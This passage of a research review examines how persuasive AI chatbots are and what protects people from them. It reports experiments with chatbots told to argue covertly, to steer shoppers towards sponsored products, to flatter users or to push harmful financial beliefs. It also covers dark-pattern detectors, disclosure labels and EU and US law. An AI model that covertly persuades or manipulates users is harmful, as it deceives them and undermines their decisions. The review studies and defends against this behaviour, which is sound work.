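Much of Mercier's evidence also concerns broadcasts and advertisements, which can't answer a listener's objections. He argues that people change their minds fairly readily when they can discuss good reasons with someone. His theory is therefore consistent with chatbots persuading people in experiments, but it leaves open how much they can persuade people when no researcher has arranged the conversation.

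### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

| Group | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
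| Ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |
| Ordinary chatbot only | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion would move someone's attitude from the middle of the comparison group past about 1% of its members, while one open conversation would move it past about 14%. The open conversation had ten to twenty times the effect, depending on the measure.

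The stealth effect may well be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, chance could produce a difference of almost 0.09 standard deviations between two of them, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial attitudes. But even if the measured effect were too low by that much, the true effect would be about 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. He accepts that AI can persuade, and he worked on the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which leading models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did.

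### Why did eight weeks do less than one conversation?

The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may not mention a particular economic policy for months. The average effect depends on how many people had a persuasive exchange at all:

average effect = share of people who had a persuasive exchange × average effect on those people

If the stealth exchanges were as powerful as the open conversation, Kalla's result would mean that about 9% of people had one (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If everybody had one, the exchanges would be about a tenth as powerful. In the first case, a stealthy chatbot could be very effective on subjects that people raise often.

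In the experiment, the stealth chatbot starts to argue only after a user has raised the policy, so its hidden instructions can't influence which users raise it. Comparing users who raised it with the stealth chatbot to users who raised it with the ordinary one would show how much discussing the policy with the stealth chatbot changes opinions.

Attention probably matters too. Someone who wants help with a tax form is likely to skim an aside about tax policy, whereas an open conversation keeps her attention on one question and lets the model make many more claims. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a remark in the first week.

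Kalla's chatbot hid its aim, but that is unlikely to explain its small effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a card shown to some participants before the conversation disclosed the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 policy issues. Hiding the aim should therefore have made Kalla's chatbot more persuasive.

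Kalla's experiment measured opinions on an economic policy, not purchases, medical or financial decisions, emotional dependence or fraud. A shopper who asks an assistant which bag to buy has raised the subject herself and is paying attention to the answer, so the two most likely reasons for the small effect don't apply to her.

### The bottleneck argument

A message changes someone's mind only if they receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. Most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because participants are made to receive the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls this "enforced exposure".

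Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, has made the best-known version of the argument that the real obstacle is getting people to notice and accept a message. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. In the earlier *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he wrote that people are sceptical of political messages in general, see many competing ones, and find reasons to discount sources they dislike. He compares today's fears with those about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that supposedly swung votes in 2016 with personalised advertising, a story that later research largely debunked.

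Simon's most concrete evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the model's text costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably pays for reaching voters. But a phishing email goes straight to the victim's inbox, which is why AI could make each click nearly 50 times cheaper in the earlier calculation but cuts the cost of persuading a voter by at most about half.

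Researchers who found large effects in experiments share some of these doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would voluntarily keep up the long, demanding conversations that worked best in their study. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which tested chatbots that voiced unexpected views on behalf of a party's supporters, warns that committed partisans may never choose to talk to such a chatbot.

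Opposing campaigns can use the same models, and if both reach the same voters, their effects may cancel out. Any remaining effect fades over the following months, as it did after the debates with champion debaters.

Kalla's experiment helps show which of these obstacles matters. The participants were already using the chatbot, so access was not the problem. A company can reach its assistant's daily users at no extra cost, but most of them use it for things other than politics.

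Getting attention may itself be part of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, counts attracting attention and building relationships as persuasive skills. Linch estimates that, by this broad definition, AI's persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. Better models may get past the attention bottleneck on their own if getting attention is a skill, but not if it depends mainly on how much time people have and what they care about.

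### Signs of AI persuasion in politics

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One candidate who used them, a Democrat in West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, but Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

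A campaign that texted 100,000 people at these rates would get 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. If each of these conversations worked as well as Kalla's open conversation, between 36 and 71 people would change their answer to a policy question. An hour is a strict threshold for a long conversation, since the experimental conversations in Britain averaged nine minutes. But even if all 1,700 people who replied had a full conversation, only about 360 (0.36% of those texted) would change their answer, and fewer would change their vote.

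The reply rate is Tadepalli's best evidence, although it comes from a single campaign. He also reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. In key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what he would expect if AI had won over voters late in the campaign. The spending and polling figures are weak evidence because an advertisement made with AI can't answer a voter's questions. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and the other causes of a four-point polling error could easily hide a small effect.

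The evidence on foreign propaganda is similar. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, from 2024, covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the operations that get caught may be the clumsiest, and models have improved a great deal since then. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can make such campaigns larger and better, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

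Opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russia's propaganda operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University followed one campaign's invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. A false story may still be useful to its makers if many people discuss it, even if few believe it.

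### Where larger effects are more likely

An AI system does not have to win a user's attention when the user starts the conversation. This was true of the secret experiment on Reddit, one of the few persuasion trials outside a laboratory, because users had invited replies. Linch reports that the AI accounts did better than 98% of human users, while raters in an OpenAI test had put the same model's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. Although the first figure is based on changed minds and the second on ratings of argument quality, in this case AI seems to have done better outside the laboratory than in it.

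People also ask AI systems for advice about money unprompted. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial with about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. Participants learned the recent inflation rate, talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, did both, or did neither. Most of those who talked to the assistant asked about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back.

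The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. It hardly changed how well they understood the economy or how uncertain they felt. So a chatbot can influence what people do without changing most of their beliefs, and an opinion survey like Kalla's would miss that effect. The assistant had no hidden aim, though, and cutting back may have been good advice.

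Salvi and colleagues found shoppers easy to steer towards sponsored books, whereas a political opinion that people already held barely moved in eight weeks. This may be because few people have a settled view on which of two unfamiliar novels is better, and a user with no prior opinion has little to check an answer against.

Without feedback, people can't learn that an adviser is unreliable. Doctors reported in 2025 that a man had poisoned himself with sodium bromide, which he had used instead of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He had no sign that this was a mistake until he fell ill. The doctors never saw the conversation, so it isn't certain what the chatbot told him.

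Finally, some deceptions need to work only once. Suppose that someone sees through 999 scams in 1,000 and that 200 reach her in a year (both figures are invented). Her chance of falling for at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A political message that moved one voter in 1,000 would rarely matter, but a fraudster can make a living by deceiving one person in 1,000. So Mercier can be right about most people and most messages while fraud remains profitable. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, suggested that scammers deliberately tell implausible stories about Nigerian fortunes so that sceptical people ignore the email and the scammers spend time only on those likely to pay. If AI lets scammers hold the follow-up conversations with little effort, they have less reason to screen people this way and can pursue the sceptical ones too.

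### Where people have recorded harm

| Domain | User usually starts the conversation | Settled opinion beforehand | Feedback on mistakes | One mistake can be serious | Harm recorded outside experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | No | Often | Very little | Seldom | Little sign of changed votes |
| Shopping | Yes | Seldom | Partial | Seldom | No good count |
| Medical advice | Yes | Seldom | Often late | Yes | Individual cases |
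| Companionship | Yes | Does not apply | Slow | Seldom, harm builds up | Lawsuits and users' reports |
| Fraud | No | Seldom | After the money has gone | Yes | Large reported losses |

Politics meets the fewest of the conditions and has the least recorded harm, which fits the sceptics' case. Fraud has the largest recorded losses, even though the fraudster usually makes the first contact. Whether a single success is enough may therefore matter more than who starts the conversation. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked workers who used AI to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies, which also requires fooling an employer only once. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

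The effects of AI companionship are the hardest to judge. Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide, but a lawsuit doesn't establish that it did. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

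The table partly reflects which harms are easy to count. A fraud victim can see that her money is gone and knows where to report it, but a customer who overpays for a bag on a chatbot's advice may never find out. The lack of recorded cases in shopping is therefore weak evidence that the harm there is small.

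## What keeps a shortcut reliable when machines can fake its cues?

A remedy can change the person who uses a shortcut, the conversation in which she uses it, or the environment that makes its cue reliable. Most experiments have tested the first two kinds, and they usually count a remedy as a success if it makes people harder to persuade. This measure can mislead, because a remedy that made people disbelieve everything, including true claims, would also count as a success.

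### Discernment and scepticism

Discernment is the difference between how often someone believes true claims and how often she believes false ones. In an invented example, a reader believes 70% of the true claims she meets and 50% of the false ones. A warning that lowers both figures by 20 points leaves her discernment unchanged, while a warning that lowers only her belief in false claims raises it. The table counts her mistakes over 1,000 claims, both the true claims she rejects and the false ones she accepts.

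| Reader | Mistakes if 90% of claims are true | Mistakes if 30% are true |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 320 | 440 |
| More sceptical of everything | 480 | 360 |
| More discerning | 300 | 300 |

General scepticism helps her only where falsehood is common.

A person warned about chatbots may also lose useful corrections. In one version of the experiment in *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that argued from evidence lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 10 points, from about 82 out of 100. A warning that halved every chatbot's influence would shrink that drop to about 5 points.

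### Recognising a persuasion attempt

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. It holds that people learn throughout their lives how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them, but use this knowledge only when they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them. A shopper who takes a friend's compliment on a coat as information about the coat may treat the same compliment as part of a sale when it comes from a shop assistant on commission. The model implies that a user who is good at resisting persuasion may not resist it from a chatbot that seems merely helpful.

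Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried to trigger this knowledge with a few sentences in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their 3,208 American participants talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning cut attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

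The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across topics. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, so "about half" is best treated as rough.

Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This gave no detectable extra protection, which fits the idea that the protection comes from recognising a possible persuasion attempt.

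The stable trust suggests people didn't turn against AI in general, but it doesn't show that they became more discerning. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade people on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also weakens accurate persuasion, such as correcting a false belief.

Warnings had less effect in two experiments described earlier, one with a chatbot that sold books and one with a flattering chatbot. People may resist more when a chatbot argues against a view they already hold.

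### Teaching people what to look for

A general warning doesn't tell people how to judge a particular claim. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) catalogued the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of them. In an experiment with 749 Americans, the researchers then taught some participants the tactics and reminded them that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Participants rated 7 true claims and 13 false, AI-written claims about recent events.

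People who had the full briefing believed true claims as much as everyone else did, about 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. On unfamiliar claims, their discernment was 0.42 points higher than that of people with no briefing. On familiar claims, the two groups were almost the same, and the average gain over all claims was small enough that it could be due to chance. This is the most direct test of the scepticism objection among these studies, and the results count against the objection, though the briefing's benefit was modest.

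The reminder mattered more for a language model than for people. Guo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate claims as if it were various American adults. Teaching it the tactics without the reminder lowered its belief in true claims and cut its discernment from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, its discernment rose to 1.96. The human participants didn't become more cynical even without the reminder, so the model predicted their response poorly on this point.

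Earlier evidence is mixed on whether teaching people about manipulation tactics improves their judgement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments in which such teaching improved discernment without creating general distrust. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which educational games made players more sceptical but did not improve their judgement.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how chatbots work by having them play a language model going through each stage of its training. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel.

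The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would lower an even chance to about 37%. With only 274 participants, the result was barely statistically significant. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the honest charity appeal, which looks more like scepticism than discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). That points towards discernment, but the groups were small, and the tutorial may have affected who paid at all.

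Ralph Hertwig, Anastasia Kozyreva and other researchers on ecological rationality favour "boosting", or teaching people skills they can use on their own in many situations. One such skill is lateral reading, which means checking a source elsewhere before reading on. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon left each site and searched for what others had written about the organisation behind it. Historians and students often stayed on the site and were misled by an official-looking name or logo.

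Lateral reading is also a heuristic, since the reader ignores most of what is on the page. It works because a website's owner controls its appearance but has much less control over what others write about it. It should also improve discernment, because a search can reveal sound sources as well as unsound ones.

Checking who published a claim is harder with a chatbot, because its answer has no single publisher to look up. The user can instead open the sources it cites or search for its main claim. Letting an AI do the checking may not teach the user anything, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* found that people corrected by a chatbot gained no lasting ability to tell true from false.

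### Revealing what a chatbot is trying to do

Telling people that AI wrote a text does little to protect them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the writer. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, and given the study's size, an effect of more than 2 points is unlikely. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why it had so little effect.

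*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. All talked to the same chatbot, which the researchers introduced as part of a campaign for the policy.

| What people saw before the conversation | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
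| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label gave people almost no new information, since 98–99% in every group knew they were talking to an AI. People who had read the instructions said they argued back more, which may partly offset the tendency Tomaino found for people to argue less with machines. They also judged the campaign more harshly.

It isn't clear which part of the disclosure worked. Everyone already knew that the campaign supported the policy, so the aim can't have been a complete surprise. The instructions also told the chatbot to hide its goal, and learning this may have annoyed people or made them suspicious.

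The experiment can't show whether people became more discerning, because it didn't compare accurate arguments with inaccurate ones. A disclosure also helps only if it is true. A dishonest campaign could publish harmless instructions and use different ones, unless outsiders can inspect the instructions in use.

### Warnings during the conversation

A separate program can watch a conversation and alert the user when it detects manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, in which an animated dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reconsider. They compared it with a briefing given before the conversation, using 30 people per version.

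| Version | Followed recommendations that came with a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert had a statistically significant effect. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than one nearby. Half of the unprotected participants chose the praised hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable alert. Requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit, although the researchers had expected it to work best.

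The dog made many mistakes. With the dismissable alerts, it caught an average of 8.7 of the 10 scripted dark patterns and raised 4.1 alerts over the other 18 replies. Human judges found almost no real dark patterns in a sample of such replies. Manipulation is probably rarer in ordinary use than in this script. If only one reply in 20 were manipulative, the same error rates would produce 44 correct alerts and about 215 false ones in every 1,000 replies, so about five out of six alerts would be wrong. Alerts are also cues, and users who kept seeing false ones would have good reason to ignore them.

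Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) measured a larger effect under easier conditions in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly tried to push them towards a harmful belief, for example by recommending risky financial decisions. For half of them, a tool called DISARM marked manipulative replies after the third exchange. Users could click on a reply to see the suspicious words, the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. People without the tool moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for people with it.

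DISARM identified the tactics by reading the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't reveal. When the researchers had a language model look for tactics in the text alone, its findings matched the human judges' hardly more often than chance. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. The experiment shows accurate alerts can protect people, but nobody yet knows how to produce them reliably from the conversation alone.

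Neither experiment included an honest chatbot. Everyone who used DISARM was talking to a manipulator, so a user who distrusted every word would have done very well. AI Watchdog's measure of success covered only the recommendations that came with a dark pattern. A better test would randomly assign people an honest or a manipulative adviser and show both groups alerts with a realistic number of mistakes. If the tool helped people tell the two apart, they would follow the manipulative adviser less and the honest one about as often as before.

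### Designing chatbots around people's shortcuts

Liu (2025) proposes in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines* that the chatbot itself should look for signs that a user's shortcut may fail, such as a one-sided answer, a confident claim with no mention of uncertainty, or a user who accepts advice very quickly. The chatbot would then change its reply before sending it.

In Liu's example, a student asks for study materials and the chatbot offers a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package" that adds little. The package is a decoy that makes the course look like a sensible compromise. A check for options that are clearly worse than another would remove or label the package. If a chatbot tells a worried patient a vivid story about a side effect, it could also say how often the side effect occurs. If it has to give a single estimate, it could add a range and a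 second estimate so the user doesn't rely too heavily on the first number.

These changes give users better information without making them more suspicious, so in principle they should improve discernment. Liu has not tested them in an experiment, and warns that too many safeguards could make a chatbot tiring to use. The changes also depend on the goodwill of the company that runs the chatbot, because a company that can detect when a customer is accepting advice too quickly could also use that moment to sell her something.

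### Making cues expensive to fake

The most direct remedy is to make the signals that AI can now easily fake hard to fake again. Twitter, now X, did the opposite in 2022. Its staff had previously checked the identity of prominent users before giving them a blue tick. That November it began selling ticks for $8 a month, and within days an impostor with a tick posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and posted that insulin was now free.

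Requiring proof that every account belongs to a different person would make it much more expensive to fake a crowd with AI accounts. Fraudsters could still rent or steal verified accounts, but that costs more than creating unverified ones. The proof wouldn't show who wrote the posts, and people who need anonymity, such as dissidents, might lose it.

A provenance record shows where a picture or recording came from. Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and other companies, attach a digitally signed history to a file. Anyone who alters the file without updating the record makes the signature invalid. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and a missing record proves little as long as most authentic pictures have none. A genuine record also can't show that a caption is true.

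Partial labelling can even make people worse at telling true from false. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. People may similarly trust unlabelled AI content because they expect a label on anything made by AI.

A call-back rule protects people against impersonation even if the voice is a perfect copy. Someone who gets an urgent request for money hangs up and calls the supposed requester on a number she already had. The Arup employee did seek confirmation, but on a video call the fraudsters had arranged. If such a check takes five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, it costs $5, so the $25 million Arup lost would pay for five million checks. Families can agree on a secret word for the same purpose.

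This rule is easy to defend against the scepticism objection because the employee treats every request the same way and needn't judge whether the caller sounds suspicious. The colleague she calls will tell her whether they made the request. The rule is weakest when the criminal also controls the colleague's phone, or when the employee is frightened and feels she has no time to call.

Developers can also limit what their models will do for a manipulator, for instance by instructing them to argue only from accurate information. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks tracked under its main safety framework, leaving it to its usage rules and other safeguards. But Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September. These limits offer little protection once someone can download a model and remove them.

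### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5 applies to an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

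The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can't escape it just by denying intent. A related ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

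The harm threshold excludes much of what the experiments measured. A chatbot hardly causes significant harm by selling someone a good book or delaying her goodbye by a minute and a half, but it probably does by talking her into a ruinous investment. Cases in between are harder to judge, because a small loss may become serious if it happens every day. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, but a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot caused them.

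Article 50's disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, says companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Further duties cover deepfakes, some published texts on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions. FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

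A July 2026 amendment delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the disclosure duties in place, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, reports that the deadline for generative systems already on the market to add the machine-readable marks was 2 December 2026, which has now passed.

Article 50 requires the kind of disclosure that had no detectable effect in the British experiment. It doesn't require a chatbot's operator to reveal what the chatbot is meant to achieve. Telling people they are talking to an AI may still matter on the phone or in a dating app, where they may otherwise believe they are talking to a person.

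A newer proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, would ban manipulation of consumers without requiring proof of significant harm. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could blacklist particular designs and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act would outlaw false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

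The ban's wording seems broad enough to cover a shop's chatbot. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it, and it would apply only a year after entering into force.

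American states have passed narrower laws.

| State | Main rule | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | July 2019 |
| New York | AI companions must remind users that they are not human, and operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide | November 2025 |
| California | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled, with extra protection for minors | January 2026 |
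| Texas | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intention of inciting self-harm, violence or crime | January 2026 |

Most of these rules concern what a chatbot is, and the Texas law covers only extreme aims. None would clearly stop a shopping assistant labelled as a chatbot from steering customers towards a worse product, though general consumer law may apply if the assistant makes false claims.

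If regulators enforce bans on manipulation well, more of the chatbots people come across will deserve trust, and relying on ordinary cues will be safer without users having to become more sceptical. But regulators can fine only companies they can identify and reach. A criminal with a cloned voice won't announce that he is using AI, so the person who answers the phone still needs to hang up and call back.
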